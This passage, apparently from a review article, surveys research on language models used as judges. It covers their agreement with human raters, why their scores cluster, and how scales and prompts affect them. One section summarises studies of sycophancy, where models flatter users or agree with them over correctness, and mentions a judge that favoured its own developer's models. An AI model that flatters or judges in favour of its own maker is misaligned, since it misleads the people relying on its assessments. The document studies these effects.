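Experts agreed more closely in *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* (Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues, 2026). Eight experts rated 80 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. Three judge models rated the same summaries, and their median was used as the panel's score. The panel's rank correlation with the experts was 0.87, while one expert's correlation with the average of the others was 0.82.

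This result compares three judges with one expert, so it doesn't show that the judges were better raters. Pairs of experts correlated at 0.76, and the formulas above suggest that the average of three experts' ratings would correlate with the average of the other five at about 0.92. Baumgärtel and colleagues also attribute the panel's lead to the smoothing effect of the median.

The mix of summaries also made the task easy. Half came from two modern language models, with average relevance ratings of about 4.1, and half from two older systems, with averages of about 1.5. If the experts had rated every summary from the modern models above every summary from the older systems, a rater who gave one score to the first group and a lower score to the second would also reach a rank correlation of 0.87. Among summaries from the same system, the judges agreed with the experts much less.

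The panel also barely separated the four criteria. Its scores on a criterion correlated at 0.87 with the experts' scores on that criterion and at 0.85 with their scores on the other three. Part of this overlap comes from the sample, because the worst system did badly on every criterion. Still, a developer who wants to know whether a summary is fluent but irrelevant should use expert ratings.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a case where annotator noise can't explain the disagreement. Nine annotators scored 300 answers from GPT-2, a small and very old language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967, unusually high for ratings of open-ended answers. Two judge models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the annotators' average. Noise in the judges' scores can't explain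 these low correlations either, since each judge gave more than 90% of the answers the same score three times in a row.

The table compares the studies. The reliability figures for one legal reviewer and for the average of the biomedical experts come from the averaging formula. The biomedical figures are approximate because they are calculated from rank correlations.

| Responses | Reliability of one person | Reliability of the human average | Limit for a perfect judge | Judge's correlation |
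|---|---|---|---|---|
| German legal solutions | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Biomedical summaries | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 answers | 0.97 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.28 and 0.34 |

Noise in the human ratings explains part of the shortfall on the legal solutions but almost none of it on the GPT-2 answers. Llama's correlation with the annotators was 0.026 on the mathematics questions, where the nine annotators are unlikely to have shared a mistake because the questions have right answers. Both judges are small models from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

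### What an average hides

An average rating can represent a view that none of the raters holds. Suppose two lawyers accept an answer's reading of a statute and give it 80, while a third rejects that reading and gives it 35. The average is 65. Adding more lawyers would make the average more stable, but it still wouldn't be the correct score if both readings are defensible. Researchers can ask the same lawyers to score the answer again later, and if they repeat their scores, the disagreement is real rather than random error.

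Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose that when more than one rating is defensible, annotators should be able to select every rating they consider reasonable instead of just one. A judge that gave the lawyers' answer 80 would no longer count as 15 points wrong. Elangovan and colleagues recommend the simpler step of reporting a judge's agreement separately for responses on which people agree and those on which they don't.

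Comparing a judge with the average of several people's ratings can also make the judge look better than it is. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three people and five judge models scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On task quality, a criterion covering requirements that a rater could check, the judges correlated with the average of the three people at 0.519, while pairs of people correlated at 0.474, so the judges seemed to do better than a person. But a judge's correlation with one person at a time was only 0.418. As with the learner essays, the average is easier to match than one person's ratings, so a fair comparison has to measure the judge and the person against the same target.

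### Experts and crowd workers

Human raters can also miss real differences in quality. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark individual errors in the output of leading translation systems. The resulting ranking differed substantially from an earlier one based on crowd workers' scores. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, a difference the crowd workers had missed. Some automatic measures agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did, so a developer who used the crowd workers' scores as the standard would have underrated those measures.

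The choice of annotators also affects how closely judge models appear to agree with people. SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries, has ratings from three experts and five crowd workers. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used a Rasch model to estimate each summary's quality, once from human ratings and once from judges' ratings. For seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.408 with all eight annotators and 0.688 with only the experts. The judges' ratings were the same in both comparisons, so the whole increase came from leaving out the crowd workers.

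Random errors wouldn't make the experts and judges agree, so the crowd workers' ratings are the more likely source of much of the disagreement. The experts could still be wrong, because they and the judges could share a bias, such as a liking for formal prose. It would be much harder to attribute disagreement to the human raters if they were as consistent as the two who scored Sunkavalli's English essays.

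Cong and colleagues also measured how much ratings differed from the values the Rasch model predicted from the summary, the criterion and the rater's severity. They called a rating task hard for a group if the group's ratings differed from the predictions by more than that group's median difference. For consistency with the source article, 74.7% of the summaries were hard for the judges and 50.8% were hard for people. For coherence, 34.8% were hard for the judges and 57.3% for people. Ratings close to the predictions aren't necessarily accurate, but if a developer can pay for human checks on only one criterion, these figures are a reason to choose consistency with the source.

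### Why agreement among judges doesn't settle the matter

When several judge models agree with each other and disagree with people, they may all be making the same mistakes, because companies train their models on overlapping text with similar methods. Tiwari's two judges correlated with each other at 0.531, well above either one's correlation with the annotators.

Mukherjee and colleagues report the figures needed to test whether noise could explain such a pattern. On linguistic acceptability, pairs of judges correlated at 0.356 and pairs of people at 0.357, but a judge and a person correlated at only 0.207. If judges and people were measuring the same thing with independent errors, a judge and a person would also correlate at about 0.356. Treating the correlations within each group as reliabilities, the attenuation formula gives

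$$\rho = \frac{0.207}{\sqrt{0.356 \times 0.357}} = 0.58$$

Researchers would approach this correlation if they compared the average rating from more and more judges with the average rating from more and more people. Adding similar judges to a panel therefore can't remove the remaining disagreement. The same calculation gives 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality, so judges and people come closest to measuring the same thing when they can check the requirements.

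A panel does help against a bias that only one judge has. In the biomedical study, the judge from Anthropic favored Anthropic's models by 0.30 points, while the judges from OpenAI and Mistral did not favor their own companies' models. Taking the median of the judges' scores reduced the effect of that bias.

The judges could still be right about linguistic acceptability. They might have picked up on something that the human raters overlooked, as the professional translators did. Settling this requires evidence other than the two sets of ratings.

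### Responses of known quality

One way to test which ratings to trust is to create a known difference in quality. A researcher can take an accurate summary, change a date or delete an essential warning, and have annotators and the judge score both versions without knowing which is which. A rater who doesn't score the damaged version lower has missed the error. Comparing the standardised gaps between the two versions' scores then shows whether people or the judge detect the damage more reliably.

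Planted errors are often more clear-cut than real ones, so a judge that catches a wrong date may still miss a weak argument. Researchers can make the test harder by planting several kinds of error at different levels of severity. They can also avoid artificial errors by using answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, but these cover only some of the work that judges do.

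### Can the judge replace an annotator?

When nobody knows the correct scores, researchers can instead check whether the judge would do as well as another annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a test for this:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each response, check whether the judge's score or that annotator's score is closer to the remaining annotators' scores. A tie counts for both.
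2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is high enough. Because judges are cheaper, its rate may be lower than the annotator's by up to 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

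Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, none passed on SummEval or on expert comparisons from MT-Bench.

Calderon and colleagues' test measures how well a judge agrees with human annotators, not how accurate it is. They proved that for numerical scores, a judge that always predicts the annotators' average does at least as well as every annotator on every response. If the annotators all make the same error, the best possible judge under this test makes it too.

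Noisy annotators also make the test easier to pass. Suppose quality and annotators' errors both follow bell curves, and a single annotator's reliability is below 0.5. More than half the time, a judge that gives every response the average score will then be closer to the remaining annotators than the left-out annotator is. Something similar may have happened on SummEval, where Mistral 7B had a correlation of 0.12 with people but did as well as an annotator 62% of the time. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but did as well as an annotator 48% of the time. Calderon and colleagues attribute this reversal partly to the uneven distribution of scores.

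On the German legal solutions written by people, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded against three of the five reviewers, which was just enough to pass. It failed on solutions written by models. Both results are uncertain because each reviewer had scored at most 21 solutions, compared with the recommended 50 to 100, and the confidence interval for the judge's success rate ran from 15% to 95%.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that doesn't need the same annotators to rate every response. It draws three human ratings for each response, replaces one with the judge's, and measures agreement among the three with Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

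The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. On SummEval, substituting Gemini 3.1 Pro for one person raised agreement from 0.60 to 0.65. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed at 0.90, and substituting even the best model lowered that to 0.61. People shared a standard there that the models didn't apply.

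One dataset of photographs had known labels, so Omar and colleagues could compare the test's results with accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of them passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

This version is also unreliable when people barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so the researchers recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs were below that threshold. A judge can also fail the test without being inaccurate. When the simulated annotators held two different views and one view dominated, a judge that followed the minority view rarely passed. Researchers who care about both views can test the judge against each group separately.

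Even a judge that rates single responses as well as a person can be wrong about which system is better. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) studied whether image generators draw better pictures after writing a plan. A judge model scored how well each image matched its subject on a scale from 0 to 2. Its weighted kappa with each of four annotators was between 0.53 and 0.58, while pairs of annotators averaged 0.53. By this measure, the judge agreed with the annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other on average.

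Two annotators and the judge then rated two images for each of 40 new prompts, one drawn from the generator's own long plan and the other from a short, correct description of the subject. The judge rated the images from the short description 0.38 points higher, while the annotators put the difference at 0.03. An earlier check had found no sign that the judge favored any version, but with only 21 images per version, it couldn't have detected a bias smaller than about 0.45 points.

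The study also compared images drawn from a correct description with images drawn with no plan, which should be worse. Both annotators and the judge rated the images from the description higher, so none of the three was scoring carelessly. This doesn't settle who was right about the smaller difference, but each annotator separately found almost no gap there. The researchers trusted the annotators and concluded only that the short description worked as well as the long plan.

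## Why do judge scores crowd together?

Researchers have proposed at least six explanations for why judge models use so few of the scores on a scale. All six could apply to the same judge, but each leads to a different prediction.

| Proposed cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The judge reports only its most likely score | Responses with equal scores differ in the probabilities behind those scores |
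| The judge favors particular numbers | The crowd moves when the numbers change and their meanings don't |
| The judge imitates the way people write appraisals | Scores are lenient and clustered where people's are |
| Training on human approval made the judge agreeable | Leniency appears or grows during that stage of training |
| The judge can't tell whether an answer is right | Scores spread out when the judge receives the correct answer or an objective measure |
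| One overall impression colors every criterion | A response gets nearly the same score on every criterion |

Scores can also crowd together when nothing is wrong with the judge, because the responses are equally good or the rubric is too easy.

### Reporting only the most likely score

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each number it might write. Developers often keep only the most likely one. Suppose a judge has these probabilities for three answers:

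| Answer | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Reported score | Probability-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 35% | 45% | 20% | 4 | 3.85 |
| Middling | 25% | 50% | 25% | 4 | 4.00 |
| Strong | 10% | 50% | 40% | 4 | 4.30 |

All three answers get a 4, although a 5 is twice as likely for the strong answer as for the weak one. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that very different sets of probabilities can lead to the same reported score.

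Reporting only the most likely score can produce ties, but it doesn't explain why 4 is the most likely score for all three answers. If the probabilities peaked at 2 for weak answers and at 5 for strong ones, the reported scores would cover most of the scale. Reporting only the peak turns a moderate tendency towards 4 into uniform 4s, but the tendency itself must have another cause.

Two studies suggest that the crowding is already present in the probabilities a model assigns to each score. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, had open models score translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9. They sampled ten scores for each text and averaged them, so less likely scores also counted, but many of the averages still clustered around 8. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in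 LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, weighted every possible score by its probability. In one of their datasets, HelpSteer2, people had rated AI answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The most common human score was 4, but four of the five judges put most of their probability on 3.

Reading a judge's internal signals has also had mixed results. Girrbach and colleagues found that these signals separated responses at least as well as written scores, so some ties do hide a preference. But *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found no gain on absolute rubrics and suggests that such methods help only to the extent that the output stage adds errors. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), written judgments sometimes captured distinctions missed by a probe, a simple classifier that reads one layer of the model's activity.

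### Favorite numbers

The numbers on the scale can affect where scores cluster. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini complete 2,284 tasks in mathematics, science, coding and general assistance, then score its own answers on several scales, keeping the answers and criteria the same.

| Scale | Most common score | Share of answers | Equivalent out of 100 |
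|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, an average of 81.5% of the converted scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0-to-100 scale. Only 16.0% did on the equally narrow scale from 6.0 to 7.0, so narrowness wasn't the main problem.

A preference for 7.0 explains why these scores cluster at that number, but not why they cluster at all, since most of the same answers also got the top score on the ordinary scale. It doesn't explain the 4.6s either, because 4.6 isn't a round number.

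The prompt also did not make clear what the top of the unusual 6.2-to-7.2 scale meant. When Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer, fewer scores on that scale disagreed with those on the 0-to-5 scale. The share that differed by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on a set of mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests. The researchers do not establish the mechanism, but the unclear maximum seems to have caused most of the disagreement in mathematics and much less of it on open-ended requests.

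Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, a study from largely the same team, reversed the scale. The description of each level stayed the same, but 1 now meant excellent and 5 meant poor. A judge that follows the descriptions should give a 2 where it previously gave a 4. Seven judges scored responses from five test sets on the normal scale, on the reversed scale, and on the normal scale again. The repeat was necessary because judges don't always reproduce their own scores. The researchers then calculated

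$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of responses that got the same score in both normal runs, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that got the equivalent score on the reversed scale. On news summaries, GPT-4o-mini repeated 90.1% of its scores but gave the equivalent score after the reversal only 65.2% of the time, a difference of 24.9 percentage points. For GPT-5.4 the difference was about 4 points. It exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and test set.

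Numerals therefore influence scores apart from their stated meanings. Random confusion doesn't explain this well, because GPT-4o-mini's reversed scores were almost as repeatable as its normal ones on a subset of the summaries. But the result isn't direct evidence that a bias towards certain numerals causes crowding. A judge that has learned to give better work a higher number would also do worse on a reversed scale, and agreement figures don't show whether the scores moved towards one numeral.

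Asking a model for random numbers is a more direct way to find its favorites. Asato and colleagues did this with five open models. Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus favored the highest numbers, while Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B often chose 1. The researchers then corrected each judge's scoring with

$$\tilde\ell(y) = \ell(y) + \lambda \log\frac{1/K}{P_{\text{random}}(y)}$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the value from which the model calculates the probability of score $y$, $K$ is the number of possible scores, $P_{\text{random}}(y)$ is how likely the model is to pick $y$ when asked for a random number, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction. The correction lowers the probability of a score if the model picks that number more often than chance.

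When the random-number prompts also described the scoring task, the correction raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama. On HelpSteer2, the correction barely changed the correlation. The judges had rarely chosen 3 as a random number, so the correction made 3 even more likely as a score. A general preference for the number 3 therefore can't explain why the judges' scores cluster there on that dataset.

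*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also suggests that judges' preferences for particular numbers only partly explain the crowding. It reports that one judge favored 4, but reordering the rubric or relabelling the scores left the overall distribution largely unchanged for every judge except the small Qwen3-8B.

### Ratings like a manager's

Managers who rate staff on five levels rarely use the bottom two and most often choose the middle level or the one above it. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) looked for the same pattern in GPT-5-mini's ratings.

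In a first study, researchers asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of S&P 500 companies, giving it only each person's name and company. On a scale from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding), about 60% got a 3 and almost nobody got a 1 or a 2. The researchers then defined the levels as fifths of the group, so that 20% of the executives belonged at each level. The model still put only 0.2% of them in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the next. Having it rate five executives at a time raised the share in the bottom fifth to just 0.8%.

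In the second study, GPT-5-mini wrote applications for three entry-level jobs at five assigned levels of quality, and a separate run of the model rated them without seeing the levels. On the scale from unsatisfactory to outstanding, it mostly gave the lowest-level applications a 2 or a 3. When the scale referred to fifths and each prompt contained five applications, it gave each rating to close to 20% of them. Some of the leniency on the first scale may have been fair, because a language model might not write truly bad applications even when instructed to.

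The third study had an objective standard. It used data from an experiment in which workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. GPT-5-mini received a worker's result on one page, along with the average and spread for all workers. On the unsatisfactory-to-outstanding scale, 56.5% of its ratings were 3s, but they were much less lenient than before. On the scale of fifths, the leniency and clustering disappeared.

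The original experiment also had human raters, who scored the workers from 0 to 100. They gave about 10 points more when the rating determined the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini's ratings didn't change when the prompt mentioned a bonus. Its average error was about 9 points smaller than the human raters' without a bonus and about 13 points smaller with one.

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned its leniency from human-written text, in which appraisals tend to be positive, but they didn't test this. Testing it directly would mean changing the appraisals in a model's training text and checking whether its ratings change too. Without such a test, the idea is hard to refute, because someone could say that lenient judges imitate managers and severe essay judges imitate strict teachers. The bonus result counts slightly against simple imitation, since the model didn't reproduce the human raters'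 generosity.

### Training on human approval

Once a model can predict text, developers usually train it on examples of good answers, which is called instruction tuning. Many then use preference training, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. If people prefer agreeable answers, the model may also learn to give agreeable verdicts, as Di Pumpo and colleagues suggested about their health judges.

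Sato and colleagues tested this most directly by comparing four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after this further training. They measured how sharply the scores peaked using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values sit close together and a few lie far away. Kurtosis rose in all 12 combinations of model and dataset for grammar corrections, but in only 15 of 28 combinations of model and language pair for translations. The largest increases were for translations from English to German, while the scores for Nepali and Sinhala were not excessively concentrated.

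The trained models were still usually better judges. Their scores correlated more strongly with human translation scores than the untrained models' scores did in 24 of the 28 combinations. Sato and colleagues point out that an untrained model may scatter its scores simply because it follows instructions badly. The study also can't separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference training, so it doesn't show that training for human approval caused the crowding.

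Other evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a bias in human labels that would lead preference training to reward agreement over correctness. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that, for four of five models, the version without alignment tuning changed its answers to follow biasing cues, such as a suggested answer, at most 4% as often as the tuned version.

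But preference training may not be the stage responsible. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three measures to test three open models for sycophancy after each stage of training. After instruction tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The two sets of results are compatible if instruction tuning causes much of the effect, since comparing an untrained model with a finished one combines both stages.

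None of these sycophancy studies measured judge scores. A judge that rates another model's answer has no obvious user to flatter, and a general tendency to please is hard to reconcile with the severe scores judges give student essays.

### Answers the judge can't check

If a judge can't tell a correct answer from a fluent mistake, it has no basis for giving them different scores. A careful rater with little information should also keep its scores close together. In the study of workers, GPT-5-mini's ratings closely followed the formula 20.2 + 0.525 × the percentage correct on the visible page. A worker with 3 of 10 images right got about 36 points out of 100, and one with 9 right got about 67. The ratings varied only about half as much as the page results, which was close to optimal because one page is a noisy measure of a worker's accuracy across all ten pages.

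If a judge's scores are close together because it lacks information, they should center on the true average. Lack of information can therefore explain a narrow range, but not leniency or severity.

In the experiment described earlier, giving judges the missing information, in this case the correct answer, more than doubled the difference between their average scores for right and wrong answers. The fading of leniency in the study of workers also fits this explanation, but that task differed from rating executives in many ways besides having an objective standard.

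A judge may also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three judges gave more than 9 out of 10 to a pitch for a for-profit tutoring company in China, although a 2021 policy had banned such businesses. The researchers then had each judge recall relevant knowledge, list its likely biases and write its own rubric before scoring. Claude 4.5 Opus lowered its score from 9.3 to 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave 9.9 and praised how the pitch handled the policy.

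Song and colleagues also tested this procedure on the writing of two models and found that agreement between judges fell. On DeepSeek-R1's writing, the average correlation between judges dropped from 0.64 to 0.43. The researchers conclude that the judges had previously agreed because they rewarded the same surface features, such as polish and a confident tone. The pitch supports that conclusion, but the drop in agreement is weaker evidence because judges that write their own rubrics are scoring different things. In the researchers' tests, sharing just the names of the rubric's dimensions restored much of the agreement.

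The judges could easily distinguish broad levels of quality. Across 32 models, average scores ran from 1.22 to 7.77 out of 10, though the models ranked second to fifth were only 0.21 points apart. Judges also tended to agree less about better models, which Song and colleagues attribute to surface features being a poor guide to good writing. Another possible reason is that correlations shrink when quality varies little. Llama 3.1 8B Base, the lowest-scoring model, also had some of the lowest agreement, which fits the second explanation better.

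Current judges can often tell right answers from wrong ones in subjects with definite answers. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim and colleagues compared scores for correct and incorrect answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Counting ties as half, the correct answer scored higher in about 91% of pairs with GPT-5-mini as the judge and about 70% with Llama 3.1 8B. An inability to recognize correct answers is therefore a better explanation for crowding when the judge is weak or correctness is harder to establish.

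In the scale-reversal study, reversing the scale affected six of the seven judges least when they rated a summary's consistency with its source, which a judge can check. Their scores for coherence and relevance changed more. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on numerals when they have something to check against. They call this a hypothesis because safety was among the most affected criteria on another test set, even though its rules were fairly explicit.

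### One impression for every criterion

Halo is the influence of an overall impression on the scores for separate criteria. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation between those scores that remained after a Rasch model had accounted for the essay's overall quality. For six cheaper judges, scoring each criterion in a separate request lowered the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. This is good experimental evidence that scoring all the criteria at once makes the scores more alike.

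Judges may be no worse than people in this respect. On one set of English essays, the judges' median correlation was 0.19, and the two trained raters had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47. On a second set, the judges' median was 0.37, and the raters had correlations of 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because the figures depend heavily on how the statistical model is fitted.

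Halo makes the scores for one essay alike, but it doesn't make different essays' total scores alike. Suppose an essay's overall score is the average of five criteria, each with a standard deviation of 1 across essays. If the criteria correlate at 0.3, the overall scores have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.3}{5}} = 0.66$$

If halo raises the correlation to 0.8, the standard deviation of overall scores rises to 0.92, because the impression an essay makes raises or lowers all its scores together. Halo therefore spreads overall scores out and can't be why they crowd together.

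### Similar answers and easy rubrics

Scores sometimes crowd together because of the judge's instructions. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) used a prompt that instructed the judge to score most responses between 6.0 and 8.9 out of 10 and to reserve scores of 9 or more for exceptional work. A judge that follows this guidance will crowd its scores, even though the same prompt also required it to use the full range.

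High scores may also be deserved. GPT-5-mini gave its own answers an average of 97.4% of the available points on Arena-Hard, but 70.7% on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The judge could evidently give lower scores, so at least some of the 5s probably reflect good answers.

Researchers can check whether crowded scores come from similar responses or a faulty judge by having several people rate the same responses with the same rubric. Suppose a judge gives 90 of 100 summaries a 5. If careful annotators also give nearly all of them a 5, the summaries may be equally good, or the rubric may be too lenient. If annotators reproducibly give a wider range of scores under a stricter rubric, the summaries differ in ways the old rubric did not capture. If the judge's scores stay bunched under the stricter rubric while the annotators' scores spread out, the judge is at fault.

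If the judge gives lower scores to summaries after even small errors are planted in them, as described earlier, its bunched scores for the originals are more likely to be fair.

### Which causes have experimental support?

Judges' preference for certain numbers and their lack of needed information are the explanations with the best experimental support. Changing the numerals on the scale changes the scores, and supplying correct answers widens the gap between scores for good and bad work. Reporting only the most likely score creates some ties, but it mostly magnifies crowding already present in the probabilities. Experiments also support a halo effect, but as an explanation for why a response gets similar scores on different criteria rather than for similar scores across responses.

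The evidence on training is weaker. In one comparison of small, older models, scores often became more concentrated on a few values after training, but no experiment has traced this to human approval. The idea that judges imitate human appraisals is still a guess.

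## Do a different scale, clearer instructions or a reference answer help?

A reference answer helps a lot when a question has one right answer, but it can make ratings worse when many answers are acceptable. Detailed instructions help on some tasks. Telling the judge to be harsh mostly lowers the scores, and changing the scale makes little difference unless the numbers themselves are misleading the judge.

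Developers usually try these changes because a judge gives nearly everything a 4 or a 5. The changes make the judge better at comparing systems only if the gap between its scores for good and bad work grows proportionally more than the scatter of the scores. A lower average or a wider range can look like progress even when this hasn't happened.

### The numbers on the scale

In their study of grading scales, Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six judge models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They took 25 items from each of six test sets, covering sentence similarity, toxic language, moral decisions, truthfulness, news summaries and chatbot answers. The agreement figures below are absolute-agreement intraclass correlations between the average human and average judge scores.

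| | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people and judges | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Average error, as a share of the scale | 11.1% | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| Reliability of the twelve people's average | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Reliability of the six judges' average | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0-to-5 scale works best, but its lead over the 0-to-100 scale is only 0.013, which is too small to rely on. Gemini's agreement with people on the 0-to-100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784 when they changed the randomness of its output.

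The 0-to-10 scale did worse by a larger margin, but the human raters may account for much of that. They were less consistent on this scale, while the judges were slightly more consistent. The drop in human consistency was concentrated among the six men, whose reliability as a group fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836, while the six women's barely changed. The judges' agreement with the men fell by 0.088 and with the women by 0.026. In groups this small, a few unusual raters are a more likely explanation than gender.

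The best scale also varied by task. Agreement was highest on a 0 to 10 scale for chatbot answers and on a 0 to 100 scale for sentence similarity. But each test set had only 25 items, so the figure of 0.570 for chatbot answers has a margin of error of roughly ±0.27, which is too wide to justify choosing a scale based on it.

The differences between tasks were much larger. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.517 for chatbot answers. The judges also disagreed with each other about open-ended work, whichever scale they used. Their average had a reliability of 0.632 for chatbot answers and 0.573 for summaries, compared with 0.899 and 0.930 for the people. Having fewer judges than people explains part of this gap, but by the averaging formula given earlier, twelve such judges would still reach only about 0.77 and 0.73.

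A newer and larger experiment seems to point the other way. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate how positive 501 sentences were and how toxic another 521 were. People had rated each sentence from 1 to 7, with 10 raters for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. The models used four scales and three prompts of increasing detail, giving 120 combinations of model, scale and prompt for each task. The researchers converted all the scores to the 1-to-7 scale. The absolute offset averaged only 0.11 points.

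| Judge's scale | Size of offset, sentiment | Average error, sentiment | Size of offset, toxicity | Average error, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, two decimals | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff find that the two finer scales do slightly better. Most of the gain in the offsets disappears when the −3 to 3 scale is left out. The remaining gain in average error probably comes from less rounding. The human reference is an average of many ratings and usually falls between whole numbers, so a judge limited to whole numbers will usually miss it even when its estimate is exactly right. If errors on the finer scales follow a bell curve, rounding those scores to whole numbers would raise the average error to about 0.40 for sentiment and 0.60 for toxicity,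 close to the 0.41 and 0.61 observed on the 1-to-7 scale. A finer scale apparently lets these judges report their estimates more exactly without making the estimates more accurate.

The scale from −3 to 3 made ratings noticeably worse only for toxicity, where it raised them by an average of 0.31 points. The researchers suspect that judges read 0 as "neutral", which is correct for sentiment. On a toxicity scale, however, a harmless sentence should get −3, and a 0 places it halfway to hate speech. Changing the scale alone could move a toxicity judge's average rating by as much as 0.93 points.

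The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a judge could give 3.7 out of 5 without rounding, and their scales differed in range but not in number of levels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked for whole numbers from 1 to 7, so their finer scales did add levels. The studies also used different measures. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an offset but still lower an intraclass correlation. The newer study also had an easier task, with short sentences and one property to rate, and its models could reason before answering.

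Both studies include toxicity, so a rough comparison is possible. In the older study, the average error was larger on a 0–100 scale (15.2% of the scale) than on a 0–5 scale (13.0%), but this result is based on 25 texts. In the newer study, the error was smaller on a 0–100 scale (9.0%) than on a 1–7 scale (10.2%).

Neither experiment measured whether a scale helps a judge tell two systems apart. Someone comparing individual responses has some reason to ask for decimals or a score out of 100, because these produce fewer ties. But the ten-point scale results for Llama 70B and InternLM showed that breaking ties helps only if the scores reflect a real preference. Someone averaging hundreds of scores gains very little from a finer scale, since rounding errors mostly cancel out except near the ends of the scale. An unusual range such as 6.2 to 7.2 is a bad idea because judges favor particular numbers.

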